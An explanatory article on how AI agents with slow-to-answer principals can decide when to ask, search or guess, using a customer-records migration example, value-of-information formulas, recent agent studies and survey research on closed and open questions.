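# How Agents Should Structure Questions to Principals Who Answer Slowly or Rarely

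## What changes when answers come late or not at all

People who delegate work cannot foresee every decision it will require. When the instructions don't cover a decision, whoever is doing the work can ask, guess or stop. Asking causes little delay when the other person is in the room, but it can hold up the work much longer when the answer takes hours, can come only at set times or may never come. Ways of asking that suit a conversation then work badly. Spacecraft operators and officers cut off from headquarters faced this problem long ago. AI agents now face it too, because people give them long tasks and then do something else.

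### Terms

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude AI models, defines an *agent* as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The *principal* is the person or body that the agent acts for and that can answer its questions. Anthropic uses "principal" in much the same sense in its published guidance for Claude. It wants Claude to ask when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous, but counts needless check-ins on simple tasks as a fault.

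A *closed question* asks the principal to choose from stated options, such as yes or no. An *open question* asks them to answer in their own words. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops work. The most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons included clarifying a vague request (13%), getting missing passwords or access (12%), and getting approval before an action (11%). Agents need both kinds of question, because choices and approvals fit a closed question well but a vague request often needs an open one.

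The *round trip* is the time from sending a question to receiving a usable answer. A reply that misses the point of the question does not end the round trip, because the agent has to ask again. A *contact window* is a period in which the principal can read and answer messages, and a *batch* is one message with several questions. A *default action* is what the agent says it will do if no answer arrives by a stated time. *Independent work* is the part of a task that does not depend on the missing answer. That last term comes from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), which presents a mathematical model of several agents that share one person's attention.

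### How common this kind of work is

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in regular or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 53 respondents who said how long a response could take, 66% allowed minutes or longer, and 17% set no limit. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had systems that could run without anyone waiting at the screen, and some of these processed requests in hourly or overnight runs. One prepared insurance approvals for clinicians.

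These figures measure how long people will wait for agents rather than the reverse. The two are connected because someone who leaves a job to run overnight is unlikely to be at the keyboard when a question comes up. The survey also found that 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a human intervened. If its human were away, an agent built that way would stop soon after it started. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own professional networks, so the percentages are a rough guide.

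A second cause of slow answers has grown since then. One person now often runs several agents and has to divide their attention among them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records of Codex, the company's agent for programming and office work. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Among OpenAI's staff, 28.6% ran five or more at once during one week in June 2026, and an employee at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent work running per day. Running several agents at once was much less common outside the company, where about two thirds of users never ran two at once that week. Tasks were getting longer everywhere. The share of individual users who handed over at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year.

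Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who already worked with parallel agents. The developers most commonly ran three sessions at once.

### An example: moving customer records

Suppose a company gives an agent 20 hours of work moving its customer records to a new system. The agent's manager reads and answers messages only at 09:00 and 17:00. The agent starts just after the 09:00 reading. If it works without a break, it will finish at 05:00 the next morning, and the manager will have read messages only once in that time, at 17:00.

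The instructions do not specify the date format for the reports, whether to merge duplicate accounts, or whether to delete inactive ones. Anyone can change the date format later, but undoing a merge is slow and expensive, and deletion is permanent.

### Four kinds of slowness

Some delays are fixed. Planetary rovers and remotely controlled machines depend on radio signals, and the principal cannot shorten the time a signal takes to travel. The agent at least knows how long it will wait and can plan around it. But correction is harder, because the principal responds to the situation as it was when the agent sent the message, and the situation has changed by the time the answer arrives. If the records agent reports 40 duplicate accounts and finds 60 more before the reply comes, a ruling on the 40 may not fit the rest.

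With scheduled contact windows, the delay depends on when the agent asks. A question sent at 16:55 waits five minutes for the manager, and one sent at 17:05 waits almost 16 hours. If an agent works day and night and sends questions at random moments, a third of them fall in the eight-hour gap between windows and wait four hours on average. The other two thirds fall in the 16-hour gap and wait eight hours on average, which makes the overall average 6 hours 40 minutes. The difficulty is foreseeing questions before a window closes, because one that occurs to the agent just afterward waits far longer.

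Most people don't keep such a timetable. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. Half of the gaps before the developer's next message lasted 1.4 minutes or less, and 90% lasted 20.6 minutes or less, but 1% lasted 13.9 hours or longer. A few very long gaps raised the mean to 46.7 minutes, more than thirty times the median.

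An agent that has already waited 20 minutes should expect to wait hours more. The shorter nine tenths of gaps lasted 20.6 minutes or less, so they contribute at most 18.5 minutes to the mean. The longest tenth must contribute at least the other 28 minutes, which means those gaps last at least 4.7 hours on average. The logs are only an approximate guide to replies, because they cover gaps before any message, including new tasks. They are still evidence against the simplest model of attention, which Wang and colleagues use. In that model, the person is available in each period with the same probability *a*, so the expected wait is always 1/*a* periods, however long the agent has already waited. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real people tend to check in for a session, answer several questions and stay available for a while.

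Finally, the principal may never reply. They may be ill, may have overlooked the message, or may have thought it needed no answer. These cases look the same to the agent, and for a long time they also look like a late reply. Oversights are common even among people who are at their desks. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed said that they most reliably missed requests for clarification and error messages, and some discovered only later that an agent had been waiting on a question. Because a reply may never come, the agent has to decide beforehand how long it will wait and what it will do then. Military commanders do something similar when they give orders to units they expect to lose contact with.

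One principal can show several of these patterns. If the manager misses one 17:00 reading in five and always catches up at 09:00, a question sent just after 09:00 waits 8 hours on four days out of five and 24 hours on the other. The average wait rises from 8 hours to 11.2.

### Why the habits of conversation fail

In a chat, a short, incomplete question is polite because the next turn can supply the rest. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026), a study of agents with incomplete instructions, contrasts this with what it calls long-horizon workflows, which are tasks of dozens to hundreds of sequential actions during which the agent cannot freely consult a human. Three conversational habits are especially harmful in these workflows.

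The first is the follow-up question. Long and colleagues describe an imagined developer whose agent is working on a data-import tool. The agent asks whether the tool should abort or skip a record after repeated failures. The developer answers, and the agent later asks whether skipped records should make the program report an error when it exits. She deals with both in one working session. If the same questions went to the manager of the records project, the agent would send the first at 10:00 and get the answer at 17:00. It would then send the follow-up and get that answer at 09:00 the next day, so two small decisions would take 23 hours. In general, a chain of *n* questions that each depend on the previous answer takes *n* round trips, however trivial the questions are. The agent could have foreseen this follow-up and asked both questions at once, noting that the second matters only if the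 developer chooses to skip records.

Another habit is to stop and wait for an answer. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with two Codex agents that work for the same person. One is preparing a daily sales report and asks which time zone defines the business day. The other is working on an online checkout and asks whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have paused, although they could do much of their work without the answers. A pause of a few seconds does no harm, but a pause until 17:00 can waste a working day. One of the developers in the Microsoft interviews called it "wasting my agent's time".

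The remaining habit is guessing quickly. In conversation, the other person usually notices a wrong guess and corrects it in the next reply, but in a long task nobody objects and the agent keeps building on it. Pu and colleagues warn that an agent which silently fills in a missing detail may carry out the wrong workflow, with cascading consequences. Suppose the records agent decides at 11:00 that two accounts with the same email address belong to one customer, and merges all such pairs. By 17:00 it has attached invoices, order histories and loyalty points to the merged accounts. If the manager objects then, the agent must split the accounts and also work out which invoice belonged to whom.

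### What a question costs and what a guess costs

An agent that avoids these habits still has to choose between asking and guessing, and six quantities describe that choice.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the customer-records example |
|---|---|---|
| g | Probability that the agent's guess is right | High for the date format if all the old reports use the same one |
| D | Expected round trip, in hours | 8 just after the 09:00 reading, 16 just after the 17:00 reading |
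| w | Cost per hour of delay | What the company loses for each hour the new system is late |
| r | Cost per hour of redoing wrong work | The price of an hour spent separating merged accounts |
| H | Irreversible loss from a wrong guess | The value of customer data that nobody can restore |
| κ | Cost of one question to the principal | The interruption, plus the manager's time to read, decide and reply |

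κ is the burden a question places on the principal. Wang and colleagues split it into the interruption when the agent submits the question and the time the person takes to answer. The split matters when the agent finds the answer itself and withdraws the question before the person gets to it, because κ then includes only the interruption. Pu and colleagues add that too many questions wear down the user's trust, an effect that is harder to quantify. If they are right, κ is higher for the tenth question in a day than for the first.

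The delay caused by a slow answer is easy to overstate, because the cost w applies only to the hours by which the task finishes later than it otherwise would. A slow principal delays the task when the agent runs out of other work while it waits. An eight-hour round trip adds no delay if the agent has eight hours of independent work to do in the meantime and the answer doesn't force it to redo work.

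Rework and irreversible loss come from guessing. Wang and colleagues leave both out because the agents in their model never act on a guess, which they name as a limitation. Real agents do guess, and how much that matters depends on g. For a missing password, g is close to zero, and the agent has little choice but to ask. Irreversible loss seems to be rare per action. Anthropic had Claude assess nearly a million actions by agents on its public platform and judged that 0.8% could not be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. But at that average rate, a long task with 250 actions would include two that could not be undone.

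The three unclear points in the records project differ mainly in r and H. Fixing a wrong date format means changing a setting and rerunning the reports, so there is little to redo and no permanent loss. A wrong merge also causes no permanent loss if the agent has kept the original records, but the repair takes longer with every invoice the agent attaches in the meantime. With deletion, H outweighs everything else. Even a guess that is 95% likely to be right carries a 5% chance of permanently losing customers' data, while the manager could answer the question in a minute.

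## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

To decide whether a question is worth asking, an agent has to estimate how much having the answer before acting would improve the outcome. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the *value of information*. Recent work on AI agents usually traces the idea to Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966).

To calculate the value of an answer, the agent estimates how well its best action would turn out given each possible answer, then averages those results according to how likely each answer is. It then subtracts the result it expects if it acts now. Before costs, the difference is never negative, because the agent can always ignore an answer. It is zero when no possible answer would change what the agent does. If the records agent must back up every account whether or not the manager wants duplicates merged, the manager's ruling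 has no value for the backup, only for the work that depends on it.

### A rule for work that the agent can redo

Suppose *L* hours of work rest on a guess, and the agent would discover a mistake only when it finishes. With probability 1−*g* the guess is wrong and the agent redoes all the work, so guessing silently has an expected cost of (1−*g*)·*r*·*L*. Now suppose the agent sends a question at the start and carries on with its guess. The answer arrives after *D* hours, so a wrong guess spoils only *D* hours of work. The expected cost is (1−*g*)·*r*·*D*, plus κ for the question. Asking is therefore worth the difference:

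**value of asking = (1 − g) · r · (L − D) − κ**

Suppose *g* = 0.8, *r* = $15 an hour, *L* = 20 hours and κ = $12. Each hour that the answer arrives before the job ends saves an expected $3.

| Round trip | Value of asking | Asking pays if *g* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $42 | 0.956 |
| 8 hours | $24 | 0.933 |
| 16 hours | $0 | 0.800 |

The guess is equally risky in all three rows, so a slower answer is worth less only because more of the work is already done when it arrives. The last column is useful when the agent has only a rough idea of *g*, because the agent needs to judge only whether *g* is above or below the threshold.

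The most important of the rule's assumptions is when someone will notice the mistake. If the manager will check the merged accounts at 17:00 anyway, she will catch a wrong merge just when she would have answered the question, so asking brings no benefit to offset κ. If nobody would notice until a month after the job ends, the damage keeps growing after hour 20, and even an answer that arrives the next day is valuable. In general, *L* should run until someone would otherwise find the mistake.

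The formula also assumes that a correct answer arrives on time. If the manager misses one 17:00 reading in five, as in the earlier example, one reply in five comes after the job has ended and saves nothing, so the question is worth 0.8 × $36 − $12 = $16.80. Using the average wait of 11.2 hours instead gives $14.40. This is too low because it counts the four hours between the end of the job and a 24-hour reply as a loss, when a late answer is worth zero before subtracting κ.

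Another assumption is that a wrong guess spoils all the work built on it. If it spoils only a third of that work, the question with an 8-hour round trip is worth nothing. If redoing work makes the project late, *r* must also include the hourly cost of delay, *w*.

When an action can't be undone, asking helps only if the agent waits for the answer before acting. Suppose deleting the wrong accounts would cost $10,000 and the agent is 95% sure of its guess. The expected loss is $500, about forty times the cost of asking. Asking and then proceeding on a guess works well for the date format, but here the wrong accounts could be deleted before the answer arrives.

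### Whether the principal is the right source

Often the agent could find the answer without the principal. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,022 information gaps in logs from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In 89.1% of the gaps, the missing information was a fact the agent could check, such as a ticket number or a refund rule. The other 10.9% concerned something only the user knew, such as what a customer meant by a "later" flight. Customer-service agents have well-stocked databases, so the share an agent can check is probably lower in work that depends more on taste or judgment.

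Li and colleagues built a system that separates uncertainty about the user's goal from uncertainty about facts the agent can look up. It samples several interpretations of the goal and predicts the agent's next action under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the system asks the user. If the next action is uncertain even under a single interpretation, it looks up the missing facts. With a small language model, the system raised the success rate from 17.4% to 28.2%, compared with 25.2% for a version that could only ask and 22.9% for one that could only look things up. With a stronger model, the full system raised the success rate from 37.1% to 48.2%.

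The system determines the user's goal before it checks facts, because the goal determines which facts matter. That order works well when the user replies immediately, but when an answer takes eight hours, the agent may do better to look up the facts for every plausible interpretation while it waits.

### When to stop looking and ask

Sorting is harder when the agent does not know whether the answer is on record. Wang and colleagues analyze this problem first for a single agent, then for several.

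Time runs in periods. In each period the agent can search the records once, do one unit of independent work, or wait. The missing detail is in the records with probability *p*. If it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1−α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1−α)ᵏ)

This chance falls with each failure, because a failed search is evidence that the detail is not there. With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, it starts at 30% and drops to 21%, 14%, 8% and 4%.

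A search costs *c*, and each period of delay costs *w*. The expected wait is again 1/*a* periods, where *a* is the principal's chance of being available in each period. Here κ has two parts, κ₁ for the interruption and κ₂ for the answering time.

Consider an agent that has finished all its independent work. Its best policy uses two limits on failed searches. One tells it when to stop searching and ask. The other tells it when to stop searching after it has asked, while the principal is away. Once it has asked, another search is worthwhile only if

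q(k) · (κ₂ + w/a) > c

A successful search at that point saves the principal the time of answering and the agent the rest of the wait, but it cannot recover κ₁ because the interruption has already happened.

Wang and colleagues work through a case with *w* = κ₂ = 1, *a* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1, and *p* and α as above. An agent that has asked keeps searching until five searches have failed. An agent that hasn't asked waits longer to do so the more the interruption would disturb the principal. It asks at once if κ₁ is 1.5 or less, after one failure if κ₁ is 3, after three if κ₁ is 8, and after six if κ₁ is 60. So an agent with an easily disturbed principal searches longer before asking than it would after asking.

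When a principal answers more slowly, it is worth searching for longer after asking. If the principal were available in only one period out of 16, the same agent would keep searching until seven searches had failed.

### Why other work can be a reason to ask sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work to do can have more need to ask than one without, even though it can keep busy while it searches. They compare two agents that are identical except that one still has a unit of independent work. For simplicity, a single search settles whether the detail is in the records (α = 1). With *w* = κ₁ = κ₂ = 1, *c* = 0.1, *a* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.5, the expected costs are as follows.

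| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

For the agent with no other work, searching first incurs a loss of 1.1, from the search and one period of delay. Half the time the search fails and the agent has to ask, which adds 4: 1 for the interruption, 1 for the answer and 2 for the expected wait. The expected loss is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.10.

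Asking first incurs a loss of 2 for the interruption and one period of delay. Half the time, the principal answers in that period, which adds 1. Otherwise, the agent searches while it waits, which adds 0.1. The search fails half the time, which adds 3 for the answer and two more periods of delay. The expected loss is 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.5 × 3) = 3.30.

The extra unit of work adds 0.50 to the cost of searching first but only 0.25 to the cost of asking first. An agent that asks can do the work while the principal answers, but one that searches successfully still has to do it afterward. The best first move therefore changes from searching to asking when *p* is between 0.42 and 0.525. Below that range both agents should ask first, and above it both should search first.

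The range is narrow, and it shrinks when the principal is slow. With *a* = 1/16 it runs from 0.488 to 0.503, because the gain from a single unit of work depends on an answer in the first period. The general tendency seems to hold beyond this example. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers from the principal under the best policy in at least 88% of the settings they tried.

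In the records project, the old reports almost certainly show the date format, so the agent should look there. The company's files may or may not contain a merging policy, so the agent should ask about it before the principal next reads messages and search the files in the meantime.

### Withdrawing a question

Searching after asking makes sense only if the agent can withdraw its question when it finds the answer. In the example with one unit of other work, if the agent can't withdraw the question and has to stop searching once it asks, asking first would cost 4.00, so it would search first at a cost of 3.60. If it can withdraw the question, it would ask first at a cost of 3.55.

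The overall saving is small because larger gains and losses nearly cancel out. The task finishes 0.75 periods sooner on average, and fewer searches save another 0.05. But the agent sends a question every time instead of half the time, which adds 0.50 in interruptions, and the chance that the principal has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, which adds 0.25. Being able to withdraw a question reduces the expected burden of asking early, so the agent does it more often, and the principal answers some questions before the agent has had a chance to search.

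Withdrawal lowered the total cost in every setting with repeated searches, but it also raised the number of answers in 19% to 40% of those settings. Counting an agent's questions is therefore a poor way to judge it.

The case for withdrawing questions may be stronger with contact windows than in this model, which applies κ₁ as soon as the agent asks. If the manager reads messages only at 17:00, a question that the agent posts at 10:00 and removes at 15:00 never interrupts her.

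Wang and colleagues assume that the agent knows *p* and α and that whatever it finds is correct, but real records can be out of date. In their model, finding a merging policy from five years ago would end the search, but a careful agent might still ask the manager to confirm it.

### Estimating what a question is worth

An agent built on a language model has no table of probabilities, so *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the model estimate them. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each candidate question, it predicts how likely each answer is and how that answer would change the probabilities. The program then calculates each question's value of information, subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, and asks the best question if the result is positive. The method considers only closed questions to keep the calculation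 manageable.

Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. They compared it with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, were prompted to use their judgment about when to ask, or asked until their confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives to each condition and had not tuned the method.

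The two exceptions matter for principals who answer slowly. Both come from a test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that mixed guessing animals, worth 1 point per correct answer, with diagnosing diseases, worth 10.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best tuned rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asks nothing) |

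The method did worse than never asking when the penalty for each question was high. An agent that asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty should not, on average, do worse than one that never asks. The negative score therefore suggests that the model overestimated the value of its questions, an error that a low penalty would hide.

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) relies less on the model's own confidence. The paper's agent uses software tools that need certain settings, and it calculates uncertainty from the number of values each missing setting could take. Suppose an export tool needs one of three file formats and a yes or no on compression, and the user has specified neither. There are six possible commands, so a random choice is right one time in six. Asking about the format raises that to one in two, while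 asking about compression raises it only to one in three, so the agent asks about the format. It also penalizes questions about settings it has already asked about, and it stops asking when the best remaining question would add too little.

On ambiguous requests, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the agent got 59.7% of tool commands fully right and asked an average of 1.39 questions. The best rival got 55.7% right and asked 2.56. But the agent treats all mistakes as equally bad, whether a wrong file format or a wrong deletion, so this measures how likely the agent is to be correct and leaves out *r* and *H*.

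Another approach measures *information gain*, which is how much an answer reduces the agent's uncertainty, and ignores the consequences. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) score a question by how much the answer raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. Calculating the score requires knowing that goal, so they can use it only in training, to teach a small model to ask questions. Their simulated user gives details only in reply to specific questions, because an overly helpful one would have rewarded vague questions too.

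On τ-bench, the trained model raised success from 15.4% to 17.8% while asking 1.3 questions per task. Without training, the same model asked 4.2 questions per task, and success fell slightly, to 14.9%. Training it instead on another AI's ratings of question quality reduced success to 13.2%, so questions that look good are evidently not always useful. Across five agent models, the average gain was 3.7%.

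Information gain and value of information can rank questions in opposite orders. If the records agent considers twelve date formats equally likely, asking which one to use removes about 3.6 bits of uncertainty. Asking whether to delete inactive accounts, a yes-or-no question, removes at most one bit. Information gain therefore ranks the date question first, but value of information can rank the deletion question first because only deletion could do permanent harm.

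*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that ask questions to reduce uncertainty with one that estimates the value of asking. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the model, the uncertainty-reducing agents were nearly as accurate as the value-based agent but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated kitchen, the value-based agent satisfied 56–59% of the user's unstated preferences, while an agent trained specifically for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

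In the same study, the simulated user could also correct a wrong answer after the fact. The value-based agent then asked fewer questions and relied on corrections, and the total number of questions and corrections fell. This is sensible in a conversation, where a correction takes one short message. With a slow principal, a correction takes as long to arrive as an answer, and the agent may have done hours of work in the meantime.

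None of these methods accounts for the round trip. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty per question, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply one based on the number of words. Both methods also cover only one question ahead, so they leave out the extra round trip a follow-up would take. An agent with a slow principal could combine their estimates of *g* with the formula above, which includes *D*.

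It is also unclear how well the methods carry over to new tasks. Li and colleagues retested two of them on τ-bench with a small model. Suri and colleagues' method scored 21.1% and Deng and colleagues' method scored 22.9%, compared with 17.4% for an agent using neither. An older approach that clarifies the request before planning scored 23.6%. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but their results are still a reason not to expect the original margins on every task.

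### When the agent is too sure of its guess

All these calculations depend on *g*, and overestimating it can cost far more than underestimating it. An agent that underestimates *g* wastes at most κ on a question it did not need to ask. In the example with an 8-hour round trip, asking is worth $24 when *g* is 0.8, but an agent that believes *g* is 0.95 calculates a value of −$3 and does not ask. The loss can be much larger with deletion. An agent that is 99.9% sure of its guess expects to lose only $10 of the $10,000 at stake, which is less than the $12 cost of asking, so it does not ask. If its guesses of this kind are right only 95% of the time, its expected loss is actually $500.

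Several findings suggest that overconfidence is common where it does the most harm. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for diagnosing diseases, where the stakes were ten times higher. Pu and colleagues found that vague wording can mislead agents more than missing information does. An agent may notice that an instruction omits the file name and ask for it, but when the wording is just "the file", agents often confidently pick the wrong one.

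More thinking does not reliably help either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked fewer questions when given more reasoning effort, apparently because they used it to improve their answer to the request as they had first understood it.

One safeguard is to generate several independent interpretations of the instruction, as Li and colleagues do, and check whether they lead to the same action. If they lead to different actions, *g* is lower than the agent's confidence in its favorite interpretation. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the interpretations come from the same model and can share a mistake. The agent can also record its guesses and compare them with the principal's later answers. If only 80% of the guesses it rated at 95% turn out right, it should use 0.8 in the formula.

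### How rarely an agent can ask when mistakes are permanent

An agent on a long task makes many decisions, each of which may carry a tiny risk of permanent harm. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) ask how often such an agent must consult its principal, whom they call a mentor. They count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including a serious medical error. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the probability of completing the whole task without one. The agent never sees these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers.

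The paper's first theorem covers an agent that asks at a smaller and smaller share of steps as the task gets longer, with that share falling toward zero. In the worst case, the probability of catastrophe approaches 1, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

The proof divides the possible situations into many regions and gives each its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about the other regions from an answer about one. If there are many more regions than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. With a million steps, 1,000 questions and 10,000 regions, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 regions and makes about 450,000 wrong choices in them. A wrong choice in the proof's construction can carry an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of getting through all 450,000 safely is still about 1 in 77,000.

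The agent can ask less and less often, and still be almost as safe as the mentor, under certain conditions:

- An action that the mentor would take in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations. This is not enough on its own, because it also holds in the worst case above.
- The mentor's way of deciding must belong to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn from examples. A standard measure of this is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases for which the rules in the family can produce every possible combination of answers. It must be finite.
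- New situations must not be too concentrated on a few hard cases. Without this condition, the family of rules has to pass a stricter test of simplicity, a finite *Littlestone dimension*.

The records project illustrates the second condition. If the manager would delete every account inactive for more than a fixed number of years, the agent can estimate that limit from her answers about a few well-chosen accounts. But if she decides based on what she remembers about each customer, the agent can't infer her decision on one account from her answers about others, so it has to ask about every one.

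When the conditions hold, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm mostly follows the rules that fit the mentor's past answers. It asks at random now and then, and also whenever a situation is too unlike those in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. If *n* numbers describe a situation and the task has *T* steps, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks very slowly, roughly as *T* to the power −1/(4*n*+2). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the limit for a million-step task is 10% of steps when *n* is 1 and 72% when *n* is 10. A better algorithm might need fewer questions.

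The mentor in this model also answers before the agent has to act. A manager who reads messages twice a day cannot answer that quickly about each of thousands of accounts, so the agent has to postpone the deletions and ask about the rule for deleting accounts.

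## Choosing between closed and open questions

A closed question is quick to answer, and the agent can act on the reply immediately, but it fails if the right answer is not among the options offered. An open question allows any answer, including one that shows the agent has misunderstood the problem. However, the reply may be too vague to act on.

Suppose the records agent asks whether to keep the older or the newer account when it merges duplicates. The manager may know that some business customers hold two accounts on purpose, one for each branch. Neither option fits them, but she may pick one anyway if she is in a hurry. If the agent instead asks why some customers have two accounts with the same email address, she will probably mention the branches. But she could write "old mistakes mostly, just clean them up", and the agent still wouldn't know which accounts to merge.

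### How long each form takes

Let *m* be the probability that the options miss the right answer, and *u* the probability that an open reply needs a follow-up. If the second reply always settles the matter, the expected times are:

**closed question: D(1 + m)**

**open question: D(1 + u)**

With *D* = 24 hours, *m* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.25, a closed question takes 26.4 hours on average and an open one takes 30. If later replies are as likely to fail as the first, the averages rise to *D*/(1−*m*) and *D*/(1−*u*), or 26.7 and 32 hours.

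The closed question is faster whenever *m* is smaller than *u*, however long the round trip is. The difference grows with the round trip, from nine seconds when *D* is one minute to 3.6 hours when *D* is 24 hours. People rarely think about the choice in conversation because the round trip is so short.

*m* depends on how well the agent understands the decision. For the date format, the agent can list nearly every plausible answer, so *m* is close to zero. For a missing password, it can't list any, so *m* is 1 and only an open question makes sense.

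The agent can often do better than either form by listing options and adding a free-text field. It then needs a follow-up only if the list misses the right answer and the principal's free-text answer is also unclear. If these two events are independent, the expected time is *D*(1 + *mu*). The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a question the records agent sends at 10:00, with the first reply arriving at 17:00 and a follow-up taking another 16 hours.

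| Form | Expected time, *D* = 24 hours | Expected time, sent to the manager at 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 30 hours | 11 hours |
| Closed question | 26.4 hours | 8.6 hours |
| Options and free text | 24.6 hours | 7.4 hours |

*Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)* (Tzolov, 2026) describes a question tool for agents built in Java, modeled on the one in Claude Code. Each question has two to four options, each with a description of its implications and trade-offs, and the user can always type a different answer. This format suits a slow principal, but the web version that Tzolov outlines handles slow answers poorly, because the program stops until the user submits one.

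Adding a recommendation to a list of options saves the principal effort. If she agrees, she can reply with one word, and if she disagrees, the reason given for the recommendation shows her what the agent has misunderstood. But both the recommendation and the list can sway her.

### How listed options change the answer

The 24.6-hour figure in the table depends on the principal noticing when the right answer is missing and writing it in. Survey researchers have tested something close to this by asking comparable groups the same question with and without a list of answers.

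Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. According to *Other Problems with Polls*, a chapter of an introductory psychology text, 61.5% chose "to think for themselves" from a list, but only 4.6% gave that answer when the question was open.

That experiment does not show which figure is closer to what people really think. The list may have reminded them of something they cared about but had not thought to mention. A list can help a principal in the same way, for instance by reminding the manager that she could archive old accounts instead of deleting them.

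A later experiment is more worrying for agents. In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott (1987) asked one group an open question about the most important problem facing the country. Fewer than 3% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. Another group was offered those four problems as options and told they could name a different one, and 60% chose one of the four. Most people evidently kept to the list even though it left out nearly everything the first group had named.

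A free-text field therefore protects the agent less than the formula implies. Suppose the list omits the right answer one time in ten, and in half of those cases the principal picks a listed option anyway. The agent gets a wrong answer 5% of the time, with no delay or complaint to reveal the error. If the question is which accounts to delete, asking is no safer than acting on a guess the agent is 95% sure of.

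Survey respondents were giving opinions on matters they may not have thought much about, and nothing depended on their answers. A manager who knows her customers should be harder to sway. But she is also busy and may assume the agent has already examined the alternatives.

One concern about open questions is that they measure how well people express themselves rather than what they think. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found that almost everyone in a set of American political surveys answered the open questions, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer.

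Schuman and Presser did not find open questions clearly superior, but in a passage quoted by Rosenfeld Media they warn that "total elimination of open questions from survey research would be a serious mistake". They advised starting with open questions and using the answers to write closed ones. An agent can do the same when a type of decision will recur. The records agent could ask early on what makes two accounts the same customer, then use the manager's reply to write options for the doubtful cases.

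### Leading questions and missing options

A list of options can mislead even if every option is reasonable. *Other Problems with Polls* describes an advertisement that reported "more doctors recommended Bayer". The doctors had chosen from a list of Nuprin, Tylenol, Tylenol II and Bayer, which left out cheap generic aspirin.

An agent can unintentionally leave out options the principal might prefer. "Should I delete the inactive accounts now or at the end of the project?" offers two options, and both destroy the data. The manager might prefer to archive the accounts or keep them, but the question makes it look as if she has already decided on deletion. Before sending a list of options, the agent should check that it includes leaving things as they are and a reversible option if one exists.

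The wording of a question can also bias the answer. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews research on several such effects, including the order of the options and *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes. "I'll merge accounts with the same email address, OK?" invites agreement more than "Which accounts should I merge?" followed by options.

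A question can also contain a false assumption. Cindy Bethel's team at Mississippi State University showed 100 people slides of a man stealing money and a calculator, then had either a person or a small robot interview them. Some questions mentioned objects that were not in the scene. When a person asked those questions, the witnesses' recall was 40% less accurate than that of witnesses who heard no false information. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* presents robot interviewers as a way around the problem. AI agents may not be equally harmless, because people often rely on them for the facts. If the records agent asks what to do with "the 212 inactive accounts", the manager will probably believe that they are inactive. The agent should state how it decided this, for example that none of these customers has ordered anything for three years.

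### What yes-or-no questions leave out

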